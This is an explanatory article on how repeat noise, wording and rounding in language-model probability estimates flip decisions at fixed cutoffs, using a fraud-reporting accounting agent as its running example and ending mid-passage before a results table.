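# How unstable language-model probabilities flip decisions near a fixed cutoff

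## What a fixed cutoff requires of a model's probability

A system with a probability cutoff acts when the probability is at or above the cutoff, and does something else or nothing when it is below. Engineers have long used such cutoffs in spam filters and credit scoring. Developers now also use them with large language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and with AI agents, which are language models with tools such as e-mail and file access. A conventional classifier normally gives the same record the same score every time, but a language model may give a different probability when someone repeats or rephrases a question, or puts the documents in a different order. If the probability is near the cutoff, that variation determines what the system does.

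Suppose an AI agent does the accounts for a company, which is its principal (the organisation it works for). While matching invoices to delivery records, the agent finds that the company has billed customers for dozens of maintenance visits that no technician logged. Its instructions are to notify the regulator if the probability of fraud is at least 0.90. The agent asks its model for the probability, gets 0.91 and sends the notice. If it had asked again, it might have got 0.88 and not sent the notice.

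The rule is exact about the 0.90. All the looseness is in the number on the other side of the comparison.

### Where the number comes from

Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model has no single probability for an answer. There are several ways to obtain one. The simplest is to ask the model for a number, which it writes as it writes any other text. Researchers call this number a verbalized probability.

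A developer can also skip the writing. The prompt ends at a point where the next token ought to be "yes" or "no", and the software reads how much probability the model gives to each before it picks one. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the step for multiple-choice labels; for two labels it comes to

P(yes) = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the model puts 0.73 on "yes", 0.07 on "no" and the rest on other tokens, the readout is 0.73 / 0.80, or about 0.91. A typed-decision model offers a third route. It answers a declared yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text, and the best-known example is Jev, from the company TypeSafe.

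These routes give different numbers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between the confidence in a model's token probabilities and the confidence it states in words, with the stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text before them. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. The score covers every token of an answer, so a one-word "yes" may not shift as far, but anyone who sets a cutoff on a token probability also has to keep the prompt the same.

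One request can yield several answers because the model's output at each step is a distribution over possible next tokens, and the software usually draws from it at random. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, while higher settings let it take less likely ones. If the model writes out its reasoning before giving a probability, one different word early on can change the argument and therefore the probability. A single-step token readout avoids the random draw, at least when no sampled reasoning comes before it. Hardware and serving software also add some variation. *Exact on Paper* (2026) reports that restarting the same model on the same requests changed 0.74% to 1.83% of the graded items, depending on which two restarts were compared.

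Operators cannot always choose the less noisy option. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran their language models at temperature zero, except GPT-5.6 Luna, which allows only a temperature of 1.0. In July 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models listed both temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported. Users in a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series, though one of them still got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1. An accounting agent built on a model that doesn't provide log-probabilities would have to rely on a probability the model writes in its answer.

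The probabilities a model writes in its answers take only a few distinct values, and Microsoft's restrictions aside, this is the property that matters most for a cutoff at 0.90. Li and colleagues collected 960 written answers from the open model Qwen3.8-27B and found eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70.1% of the total. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three benchmarks and found between one and thirteen distinct confidence levels for each combination of model and benchmark. Raising the cutoff from 0.91 to 0.94 may therefore change no decisions, because no answer falls in between. With a cutoff at 0.90, however, a slip from 0.90 to the next value the model tends to write, perhaps 0.85, reverses the decision.

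Sun and colleagues also warn against confusing a model's confidence in its answer with the probability of fraud. If a model answers "no, confidence 0.95", the probability of fraud is 0.05. An agent that compares the 0.95 with its cutoff will report a company it has just cleared.

### Estimates, flips and log-odds

An estimate is the probability a model gives for one stated claim in one run. The rule is to act when the estimate is at or above a fixed probability, called the cutoff. A flip occurs when a change that should not matter alters the decision on the same case. With a cutoff of 0.90, a move from 0.91 to 0.89 is a flip, but a larger move from 0.30 to 0.60 is not, because both estimates are below the cutoff.

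A fixed cutoff requires a model's probabilities to be stable, not only its choices. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the same 50 comparison items twice to each of five typed-decision models. Four picked the same option every time, and the fifth did so in 96% of pairs. The probabilities still moved slightly, which according to the paper adds noise to any result that depends on a threshold.

The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision differs between two runs or two versions of the prompt, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which two were compared. If an auditor sends 100 invoice files through the agent twice and seven get different decisions, the flip rate between two single runs is 7%. Comparing one run with the majority decision of many runs gives a different rate. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures how often a language model contradicts itself when grading other models'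 answers. In that study, a single trial matched the majority verdict of 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Two single trials will disagree at least as often as one of them disagrees with the majority, because each can differ from the majority independently.

Distances between probabilities need some care as well. Near 0.50, five percentage points are a small matter. Between 0.90 and 0.95 they take the odds of fraud from 9 to 1 up to 19 to 1. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), put such moves on a common scale:

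| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 to 1 | 1.73 |
| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

In log-odds, the step from 0.90 to 0.95 is nearly four times the step from 0.50 to 0.55. Log-odds also match how evidence should change an estimate. If a document is three times as likely to exist when there is fraud as when there is none, then by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of fraud by three, which adds about 1.1 to the log-odds from any starting point. That raises a probability of 0.75 to 0.90, and one of 0.90 to 0.96. We can therefore compare the effect of rewording with the strength of evidence needed to move the estimate as far.

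### What may change, and what ought to change the answer

Between one estimate and the next, five things can differ. Only a change in the evidence gives a reason for a different number.

| What changes | In the invoice case | Name of the variation | Should the estimate move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run | The agent sends the identical request again | Repeat noise | No |
| The wording | "How likely is fraud?" becomes "What is the probability of fraud?" | Wording noise | No |
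| The order of the evidence | The delivery log comes before the invoices instead of after them | Order effect | No |
| The logical form of the question | The agent asks how probable it is that there is no fraud, and subtracts from one | Incoherence | No |
| The evidence | Signed delivery notes turn up for half of the visits | None: the estimate is doing its job | Yes |

The effect of wording is the hardest of these to isolate. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares requests for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, between 0% and 100%, and between 0 and 10, along with versions that say "confidence" instead of "probability". Most readers would take these as the same request. Other rewordings change the task slightly. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) had three models pick genes from a fixed table of statistics under two similar prompts, one stressing statistical significance and the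 other the size of the effect. The lists from Google's Gemini 3 under the two prompts had a Jaccard overlap (shared items divided by all items on either list) of only 0.08. Riasat grants that the change of emphasis may have altered what the prompt asked for, so wording noise may not account for the whole difference. Repeated runs under each prompt were still highly stable, so a developer who tested an agent only by resending the same request would have missed the difference.

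Changing the order of the evidence raises a similar problem. Shuffling dated invoices doesn't change the evidence, but if the agent has an undated log whose order is the only clue to what happened first, shuffling it destroys information, and the estimate may reasonably change.

For the logical form, suppose the agent gets 0.91 for "the company is committing fraud" and 0.20 for "the company is not committing fraud". It reports if it uses the first answer, but stays silent if it uses the second, which implies a fraud probability of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. The two answers sum to 1.11 instead of 1, and this difference of 0.11 is the complement gap. No single probability distribution could have produced both answers, and the instruction to report at 0.90 doesn't specify which to use.

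### Stability and accuracy

If a model returns 0.95 for every set of accounts, rewording the question or reordering the files never changes its decision, but it reports every firm, including honest ones.

Suppose 90 of every 100 companies in a group of cases are committing fraud, and a model run five times on one of these companies gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.96, 0.88, 0.93 and 0.89. The average is exactly 0.90, the best estimate the evidence allows. Yet two of the five runs lead to a report and three do not, so whether an agent that runs the model once reports the company depends on which result it happens to get.

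Both patterns appear in experiments. In one of Riasat's borderline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer in all ten runs, and that answer had nothing in common with the statistical reference. This is only one dataset, but it shows that a perfectly repeatable answer can still be wrong. A stable average can also hide large changes on some items. *ClosureBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about what may be inferred from missing facts, reran its 960 items at temperature 1. Overall accuracy changed by less than one point for four of the models, but DeepSeek Pro lost 16.32 points on the cases where the answer should switch with the assumption. Errors that cancel out across a benchmark still matter when a regulator sends a notice to a single company, because that company is affected only by the decision in its own case.

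Coherent probabilities can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues note that when exactly one of three labels applies, a system could be perfectly coherent by assigning one third to every label and two thirds to every negation without looking at the item. A reporting rule needs probabilities that are roughly right and that stay on the same side of the cutoff when nothing relevant has changed. The second property is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know whether the company is guilty.

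### Cutoffs already in use

Automated systems already use cutoffs to decide whether to flag a claim or pass a case to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes a system with two cutoffs that accepts cases above the upper one, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to a reviewer. The paper proposes using it for fraud detection, financial auditing, medical triage and content moderation. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a single cutoff when grading model outputs. Jev's verdict stands if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise a stronger model judges the item from scratch.

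*RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), an inspection system for industrial surfaces, uses a cutoff of 0.90. Its image classifier fell short of that confidence on 237 of 270 test samples, all of which went to human review, though it had misclassified only two of them. This is poor automation, and the paper reports no systematic attempt to tune the cutoff. But the harm from the badly placed cutoff was extra work for reviewers.

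When a model can either act or refer a case to a person, a standard way to set the cutoff is to compare the expected costs of the two. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) assigns a cost W to a wrong action and H to a human check. If the model is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, which is no more than H when p is at least 1 − H/W. A cutoff of 0.90 therefore suits a case where a mistake costs ten times as much as a check. This result assumes calibrated estimates, meaning that nine in ten of the cases given a probability of 0.90 turn out true. Without a stated cutoff, the eight models in the paper's experiments behaved as if they had very different ones, from about 53% to over 100%. A cutoff over 100% means that the fitted line implied a model would escalate most cases even at full accuracy. Writing 0.90 into the instructions is an attempt to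 replace these implicit cutoffs with a common one, but it does not make the model's probability estimates more stable.

A false accusation may do more harm than a missed detection, so *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector of AI-written peer reviews, can send low-confidence cases to manual review. At a threshold of 0.80, it classifies 79% of reviews on its own, with 94.7% accuracy on those, and a person can check the rest before anyone is accused.

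The accounting agent has no such stage. When its estimate reaches the cutoff, the allegation goes to the regulator, and nobody can take it back. The company can send a correction, but the regulator has already read the notice and may have opened a file. A mistaken decision to stay silent is usually easier to repair, since the agent can look again next month. But an agent that reviews the same invoices every month produces a new estimate each time, which may differ from the last, and a single estimate of 0.90 is enough to send the allegation.

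## From spread in the estimate to flipped decisions

If someone sent the same invoice file to the accounting agent thousands of times, the estimates would scatter around an average, and some share of them would be at or above the 0.90 cutoff. That share is the file's crossing probability, the chance that a single run reaches the cutoff. We can calculate the chance of a flip from it.

### One company, two runs

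The usual first model of such scatter is the normal distribution, the bell curve. Let μ be the mean of the estimates for one company, σ their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) and τ the cutoff. The crossing probability is

p = Φ((μ − τ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations from its centre. Take a company with a mean of 0.88, a standard deviation of 0.04 and a cutoff of 0.90. The mean is half a standard deviation below the cutoff, and Φ(−0.5) is 0.31, so the agent reports this company in 31% of runs.

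Two runs disagree when one leads to a report and the other does not. This can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p), so the probability of disagreement is 2p(1 − p). For the company at 0.88, that is 2 × 0.31 × 0.69, or 43%.

| Mean estimate | Crossing probability | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.82 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.84 | 6.7% | 12% |
| 0.86 | 16% | 27% |
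| 0.88 | 31% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.92 | 69% | 43% |

A less noisy model narrows the range of means around the cutoff where flips are common, but it doesn't lower the 50% in this table. If σ is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the company at 0.88 flips in 4.4% of pairs of runs rather than 43%, but a company at exactly 0.90 still flips in half of them.

A standard deviation of 0.04 is about what one careful forecasting system produced. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) had an agent search the web, compute a starting probability from a quantitative model and adjust it for recent news. They ran the whole procedure five times on each of 50 prediction-market questions. The average standard deviation per question was 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. They call the forecasts highly stable, and by most standards they are. But the questions concerned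 events such as share prices, not wrongdoing, and 4 to 6% of them had a standard deviation of 0.10 or more.

σ can combine different kinds of noise. If repeat noise and wording noise are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add, so a standard deviation of 0.03 for repeat noise and 0.04 for wording noise gives a combined σ of 0.05. This value applies when each run uses its own wording. When two runs use the same wording, σ is 0.03, and the estimates vary around the mean for that wording.

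### Counting decisions instead of modelling estimates

The crossing probability above relies on the bell curve, but 2p(1 − p) does not. It needs only two independent runs with the same p, so a tester can estimate the flip rate from the decisions alone. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* deals with this problem for code benchmarks, where each run passes or fails. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) assigns each problem a hidden success probability and treats the runs as independent draws. If a share p̂ of R runs passes, the unbiased estimate of p(1 − p) is

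R / (R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂),

and twice that estimates the chance that two runs disagree. The factor R / (R − 1) matters when there are few runs. Suppose two of three runs report a company. Then p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.22, and the correction and the doubling bring it to 0.67. That is simply the share of pairs that disagree, two out of the three possible pairs.

The same counting makes published figures comparable. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had models decide, three times on identical data, whether financial returns were predictable. For the model labelled Opus, all three conclusions matched in 80% of the samples without a real signal and in 85% of those with a weak one. On average, 17.5% of samples had a split result. When three yes/no answers are split, two of the three pairs always differ, so the chance that two runs disagree is two thirds of 17.5%, or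 about 12%, which is the figure the paper gives. The corresponding figures are 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The older Qwen3-32B was unanimous in only 45% and 15% of the samples, which gives 47% disagreement between two runs, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. These numbers are rough because each condition had only 20 samples. "Not unanimous in three runs" and "different in two runs" are different measures of the same behaviour, and the first is always larger.

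So far, software has compared the estimate with the cutoff, so only the estimate has been random. If a developer writes the cutoff into the prompt and leaves the comparison to the model, the comparison can go wrong too. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave open models a stated probability that an answer was correct and a threshold for giving that answer. A model that followed the rule would always answer above the threshold and never below it. Instead, the models' probability of answering rose gradually with the stated probability, with slopes of 0.02 to 0.98 in log-odds. For example, a model with a slope of 1 that acts half the time at a stated 0.90 would act on a stated 0.80 in 31% of runs, and two runs at that same stated probability would disagree 43% of the time. The tested models followed the threshold more closely when the prompt contained only the probability, without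 a question or answer. An agent reviewing a company's accounts has more than a probability in its prompt, so the comparison belongs in the software.

### A thousand companies

An operator usually wants to know how many decisions will change across all cases. A decision changes between two runs when the cutoff lies between their estimates, which is more likely when the estimates are further apart.

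For normal noise, the average gap between two runs is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. With σ at 0.04 it is 0.045. Let f be the density of case means near the cutoff, meaning the share of cases per unit of probability. The flip rate between two single runs is then approximately

flip rate ≈ 2σf / √π.

If 100 of 1,000 companies have means between 0.85 and 0.95, a tenth of the cases lie in a band 0.10 wide, so f is 1. The flip rate is 4.5%, so about 45 companies would get a different decision on a second run. If only 10 companies lie in that band, f is 0.1 and the expected number of changed decisions is four or five. The flip rates differ even though the model and its noise are the same, so you can't apply a flip rate from one set of cases to another without knowing how many cases in each are near the cutoff.

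The approximation assumes that f hardly changes within a few standard deviations of the cutoff. This is doubtful for a cutoff of 0.90, because two standard deviations above it is 0.98, which is close to the maximum of 1.

Where it does hold, the flip rate is the density times the average gap, whatever the shape of the noise. For the typed-decision model Jev, Li and colleagues found an average difference of 0.012 between two identical requests, which would change about 1.2% of decisions if f is 1. The same reasoning applies when a reworded prompt shifts every estimate in one direction. If the new prompt adds 0.03 to each estimate, every company between 0.87 and 0.90 moves from silence to a report and none moves the other way. When f is 1, this affects about 3% of all companies.

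Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, applies nearly the same formula to a change inside the model. Developers compress models to save memory, which slightly alters the scores of possible next tokens. The decision here is which token scores highest, and it flips when the runner-up overtakes the leader. The flip rate is roughly the density of leads near zero times half the average size of a shift. The formula uses half because a lead is never negative, so only shifts against the leader can cause a flip, whereas companies lie on both sides of a cutoff and can cross it in either direction. This assumes that shifts favor and hurt the leader about equally, and Felicio found that, in the median configuration, 50.4% of shifts went against the leader when the lead was small.

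### The square-root law

Reliability studies often report the correlation between two runs across many cases, or the share of the total variance that comes from noise, instead of σ. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an exact formula that converts such figures into flips. The paper uses it to analyse how a model's verdict on one item changes when other items share the prompt, but the formula applies to any two runs or prompt versions that meet its assumptions.

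The formula treats the scores from the two runs as bivariate normal: each set of scores follows a bell curve across cases, and the pair has a correlation ρ. Rescale the scores so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation 1, and let h be the cutoff on that scale. The two decisions differ with probability

Ψ(h, ρ) = (1/π) ∫ e^(−h²/(1+r)) / √(1 − r²) dr, with r running from ρ to 1.

If half of all cases pass, the cutoff is at the median, h is 0, and the integral reduces to arccos(ρ)/π. Now write D for 1 − ρ, which is the share of the variance that comes from noise. When D is small, the flip rate is close to

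√(2D) / π × e^(−h²/2).

This is the density-times-gap formula with the density taken from a bell curve. The share of decisions that flip grows roughly with the square root of the noise variance. At a median cutoff, 4.5% of decisions flip if noise makes up 1% of the variance, and 14.4% flip if it makes up 10%. Ten times the noise variance therefore produces only about three times the flips. To cut the flips to a tenth, an engineer has to cut the noise variance to about a hundredth.

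The square root appears because variance is a squared quantity, while flips depend on how far the estimate moves. Noise with a hundredth of the total variance has a tenth of the total standard deviation, which is a noticeable distance when many cases are near the cutoff. Felicio found the same pattern in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, grows with the square of a small displacement. Token flips grew roughly as the square root of this divergence, with fitted exponents near, but not exactly, one half.

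Xie and Alanwar fitted their bell-curve model to pairs of verdicts, then tested it by predicting a quantity they had not fitted, the share of items whose verdicts were not all the same across six prompts. The true shares ranged from 24.5% to 49.9%, and the average error was 0.4 points. With fifteen prompts, the model predicted too few divided items, by 1.8 points on average. They take this as a sign that the surrounding text matters more for some items than for others, whereas the model gives every item the same noise. The estimated noise share also changed with where the cutoff fell on the rating scale, by a factor of up to 5.2 on one task, so a correlation estimated at the middle of the scale may give poor predictions for a cutoff of 0.90.

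### When few cases pass

A cutoff for reporting wrongdoing should be high enough that few companies reach it. Moving the cutoff away from most of the cases lowers the flip rate, because fewer companies are near it, but it also makes the reports themselves less repeatable.

With a correlation of 0.96 between runs and a cutoff that 5% of companies pass, the formula gives a flip rate of 2.3%. Among 1,000 companies, each run reports about 50, and 23 decisions differ between the runs. Roughly half of those 23 are companies that only the first run reported, since both runs produce about the same number of reports. So 11 or 12 of the first run's 50 reports, or about 23%, would not recur in the next run.

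| Correlation between runs | Flip rate, median cutoff | Flip rate, 5% of cases pass | Reports that would not recur, 5% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.96 | 9.0% | 2.3% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 14.4% | 3.6% | 36% |

With a median cutoff and a correlation of 0.96, only 9% of the reports would not recur. This share is lower than at the 5% cutoff because the reported companies are, on average, further above the line. In a bell curve, cases above the median exceed it by an average of 0.80 standard deviations, while cases above the 5% cutoff exceed that cutoff by only 0.42. Most companies that pass a high cutoff pass it narrowly, so a small change in the estimate is enough to drop them. At a cutoff that 1% pass, the share of reports that would not recur rises to about 30%, while the overall flip rate falls to 0.6%. An operator who looks only at the overall rate would conclude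 that the stricter cutoff had made the system more stable.

A correlation of 0.96 between repeated calls is not a pessimistic choice. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a given company and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, three times for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance lay between responses and the rest between repeated calls, so the correlation between two calls was about 0.96. That is ample for predicting what executives will say in a survey, and they averaged the three calls anyway. They were measuring optimism rather than the probability of fraud, and nobody reports a company to a regulator because its optimism score is in the top 5%. But a developer who saw a correlation of 0.96 in a test report would probably conclude that the model was stable enough.

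The 23% depends on the bell-shaped population. If the fraudulent companies formed a separate group with means around 0.98 and no others came above 0.75, almost no companies would be near 0.90 and nearly every report would recur. The correlation could still be 0.96. A tester needs to know how the estimates are distributed around the cutoff. When reports are rare, that takes a large sample, because only a few dozen of 1,000 companies may be close enough to the cutoff for a decision to flip.

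### Probability points or log-odds

Comparing probabilities, such as 0.88 and 0.90, gives the same decision as comparing their log-odds, 1.99 and 2.20. The choice of scale matters when someone measures σ on one set of cases and applies it to another, because a σ that is constant on one scale varies with the estimate on the other.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.34 in log-odds, which is about how far the estimate should move on seeing a document 1.4 times as likely under fraud as without it. At a mean probability of 0.50, one standard deviation is about 8 percentage points. At 0.90 it is about 3 points, which moves the estimate up to 0.927 or down to 0.865. A tester who measured a spread of 8.5 points on even-odds cases and assumed the same spread near the 0.90 cutoff would expect the decision for a company at 0.80 to flip in 21% of pairs of runs. If the noise has the same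 spread in log-odds at every probability, the correct figure is 1.7%.

Whether the two sides of the cutoff are equally risky also depends on the scale. Companies at 0.85 and 0.95 are both five points from 0.90. With a standard deviation of 0.04 on the probability scale, each flips in 19% of pairs. With a standard deviation of 0.34 in log-odds, the one at 0.85 flips in 16% and the one at 0.95 in less than 3%, because five points above the cutoff cover a much larger distance in log-odds than five points below it. With a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the bell curve on the probability scale also places 11% of the estimates above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

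Log-odds avoid that problem, but they are infinite for an answer of exactly 0 or 1. Analysts replace such answers with values like 0.01 and 0.99, and the choice of values can strongly affect the result. When Li and colleagues changed these limits to 0.05 and 0.95, the gap between two systems on one of their log-odds measures fell from 1.74 to 1.24, although the underlying answers were the same. Neither scale can be assumed right in advance, so it is safest to measure the scatter on cases whose means are near the cutoff, where a spread of 0.03 or 0.04 in probability can be used directly and the choice of scale matters less.

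### Rounded answers

The analysis so far has assumed that the estimate can take any value, but the probabilities a model writes mostly take only a few. Of the 960 written answers Li and colleagues collected, 96.5% were one of five values. A distribution concentrated on five values has no useful density f, because f would be zero between those values and infinite at them.

Suppose the model writes 0.85 for a company in 30% of runs, 0.90 in 40% and 0.95 in 30%. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.039, almost exactly the values in the first row of calculations for a company at the cutoff. The normal model gives a crossing probability of 50%, but the agent reports the company in 70% of runs if the rule is "at least 0.90" and in 30% if it is "above 0.90". Most people drafting an instruction would treat these two phrases as interchangeable. Under either rule, two runs disagree 42%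 of the time, so a repeat test would not reveal that changing "at least" to "above" cuts the chance of a report by more than half.

Across many companies, the effect can be larger than the effect of the noise. If the model writes exactly 0.90 for 120 of 1,000 companies, replacing "at least" with "above" or raising the cutoff to 0.91 changes all 120 decisions from reporting to not reporting. Under the smooth formula with f at 1, raising the cutoff by 0.01 would change about ten decisions.

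Jev's answers come in steps of 0.01, so the jumps are smaller but still present. With either kind of model, a tester can count results instead of assuming a bell curve, by sending each file several times, recording how often each value appears, and adding up the shares at or above the cutoff. Placing the cutoff between two values that the model commonly writes, say at 0.93 rather than 0.95, makes "above" and "at least" equivalent, but it doesn't prevent flips when the model moves from one value to the other between runs.

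### The same pattern in manufacturing

Decisions near a cutoff also flip in manufacturing. Factories approve parts using a capability index, which is the distance from the average measurement to the nearer tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations of the measurements. A common rule is to approve parts when the index is 1.33 or higher. Factories calculate the index from a limited sample, so a second sample of the same parts would give a slightly different value and sometimes a different decision.

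Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times. For each dimension, they drew 5,000 new samples of 32 from the existing measurements, with replacement, and recomputed the approval decision for each sample. Their "flip rate" is the share of samples that went against the more common decision. The median flip rate was zero, but the rate was above 20% for 7.84% of the dimensions and above 30% for 4.77%. Because this rate compares single samples with the majority, two samples disagree with each other more often than it suggests, 32% of the time at a flip rate of 20% and 42% at a rate of 30%.

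The unstable dimensions were those with an index near 1.33, and reversals were negligible beyond about 0.5 from that cutoff. As with the accounting agent, the chance of approval is Φ of the distance to the cutoff divided by the spread of the estimate. Taking more measurements narrows the band in which the verdict is in doubt, but a part whose true index is exactly 1.33 still tends towards a 50% chance of approval. About 11% of all dimensions lay within 0.29 of the cutoff, and the proportion was almost the same among the 582 that passed a test for normality, so the crowding there did not come from a few dimensions with non-normal measurements.

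These figures also provide a rough check of the population formula. With 32 measurements, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so two samples differ by 0.20 on average. Since 4.55% of the dimensions lay within 0.10 of the cutoff, the density there is about 0.23 per unit. Multiplying this density by the average difference gives a flip rate of about 4.5% between two samples, which is consistent with a population where most verdicts never change and a few change nearly half the time. A factory that tested its approval rule on a handful of randomly chosen parts could easily pick only stable ones. Similarly, testing the accounting agent on plainly honest and plainly fraudulent companies would give no information about the company at 0.88.

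## Repeating the identical request

An operator can see how much the estimate for the company at 0.88 varies by repeating the same request. The differences between the answers, called repeat noise, have two main causes. The software may pick tokens at random, and the arithmetic behind the token probabilities doesn't always give exactly the same result.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that an agent assembles the model's input from its memory, retrieved documents, tool results and the state of the outside world. If the accounting agent searches the delivery records again on each run, or its prompt includes the time, the model may get different inputs even when the operator types the same instruction. To measure repeat noise alone, a tester has to save the complete input and resend it.

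### Drawing the next token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T),

where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. A pseudo-random number generator then makes the draw. Lowering T shifts probability towards the tokens that were already ahead. Researchers call a temperature of zero, with no draw at all, greedy decoding.

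Suppose the model is about to write its estimate for a company as a single token. At a temperature of 1, it has a 40% chance of writing 0.85, a 35% chance of writing 0.90 and a 25% chance of writing 0.95. If the agent reports any company with an estimate of at least 0.90, it reports this one in 60% of runs. At a temperature of 0.5, it does so in 54%. At zero, it never reports the company, because 0.85 is the most likely single number, even though 0.90 and 0.95 are more likely combined. Temperature zero makes the decision repeatable here, but it is the decision that only 40% of runs at temperature 1 would reach.

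A developer can also keep the temperature above zero and fix the seed, so that the random number generator makes the same draws each time. Hydari and Iqbal note that this reproduces the output only if the model, its input, the decoding settings and the numerical computation also stay the same. The numerical computation is the hardest of these to control.

### Sums that depend on other people's requests

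Computers round the numbers they store, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. The smallest number above 1 that BF16 can store is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

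A model's logits come from long sums, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts and computes in parallel. To save time, a server processes several requests together in a batch. Other users' requests in the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds the parts, and so change the rounding errors in the accounting agent's estimate.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when the same question is run in different batches. They put each of ten exam questions into batches with other randomly chosen questions, 50 times per setting, on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of processor. They compared probabilities only up to the point where any run produced a different token, so every comparison used the same preceding text. For about 90% of the token probabilities, the highest and lowest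 values in the 50 runs were less than 0.01% apart. For roughly 1%, the gap reached 5%.

Most of the tracked probabilities, however, were close to zero and hardly moved, while those in the middle of the scale varied most. Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, and that the softmax function shrinks this variation near 0 and 1. For two competing tokens, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. The same change therefore moves a probability of 0.50 nearly three times as far as one of 0.90. Fu and colleagues give the range of large variation as 0.1 to 0.9 in one place and 0.2 to 0.8 in another, so a cutoff of 0.90 is either at the edge of that range or just outside it.

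For a yes/no readout, the gap between the two logits is the log-odds, so their result supports treating this kind of noise as roughly constant in log-odds, at least when the software reads the probability directly from the tokens. The result also gives a rough estimate of the noise's size. The range of 50 draws from a bell curve is about 4.5 standard deviations, so a range of five percentage points corresponds to a σ of about 0.011. Li and colleagues' average difference of 0.012 between identical requests to the typed-decision model Jev implies about the same σ. With that much noise, the company at 0.88 would reach the cutoff in about 3% of runs, compared with 31% when σ is 0.04.

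The evidence on batch size is mixed. Fu and colleagues found more variation as batches grew from 2 to 16 requests, while Yuan and colleagues found more as batches shrank from 32 to 8. The results aren't quite comparable, because Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring requests on a single GPU, whereas Yuan and colleagues varied both the batch size and the number of GPUs. An operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't choose the batch size or the number of GPUs.

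### How one token changes an argument

Small errors in the probabilities matter most when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues ran a model on the same question under two configurations and show a point where the two most likely next tokens were "know" and "have". "Know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Under greedy decoding, that reversal changes the word, so every later token comes after different text.

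The log-odds between the two words had shifted by about 0.12, enough to move an estimate of 0.90 to about 0.91. The estimate changes only by that much when the software reads it directly from the token probabilities. But if the model reasons first, a shift of this size early on can lead it to look at a different invoice, and the final number may be far from the original.

Long reasoning gives this more chances to happen. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of changing, about 3% of 300-token answers would contain a change, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. Real tokens don't all carry the same risk, but Yuan and colleagues found a large difference between models that reason at length and models that don't. They ran four open models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. These are the results on AIME'24,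 a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

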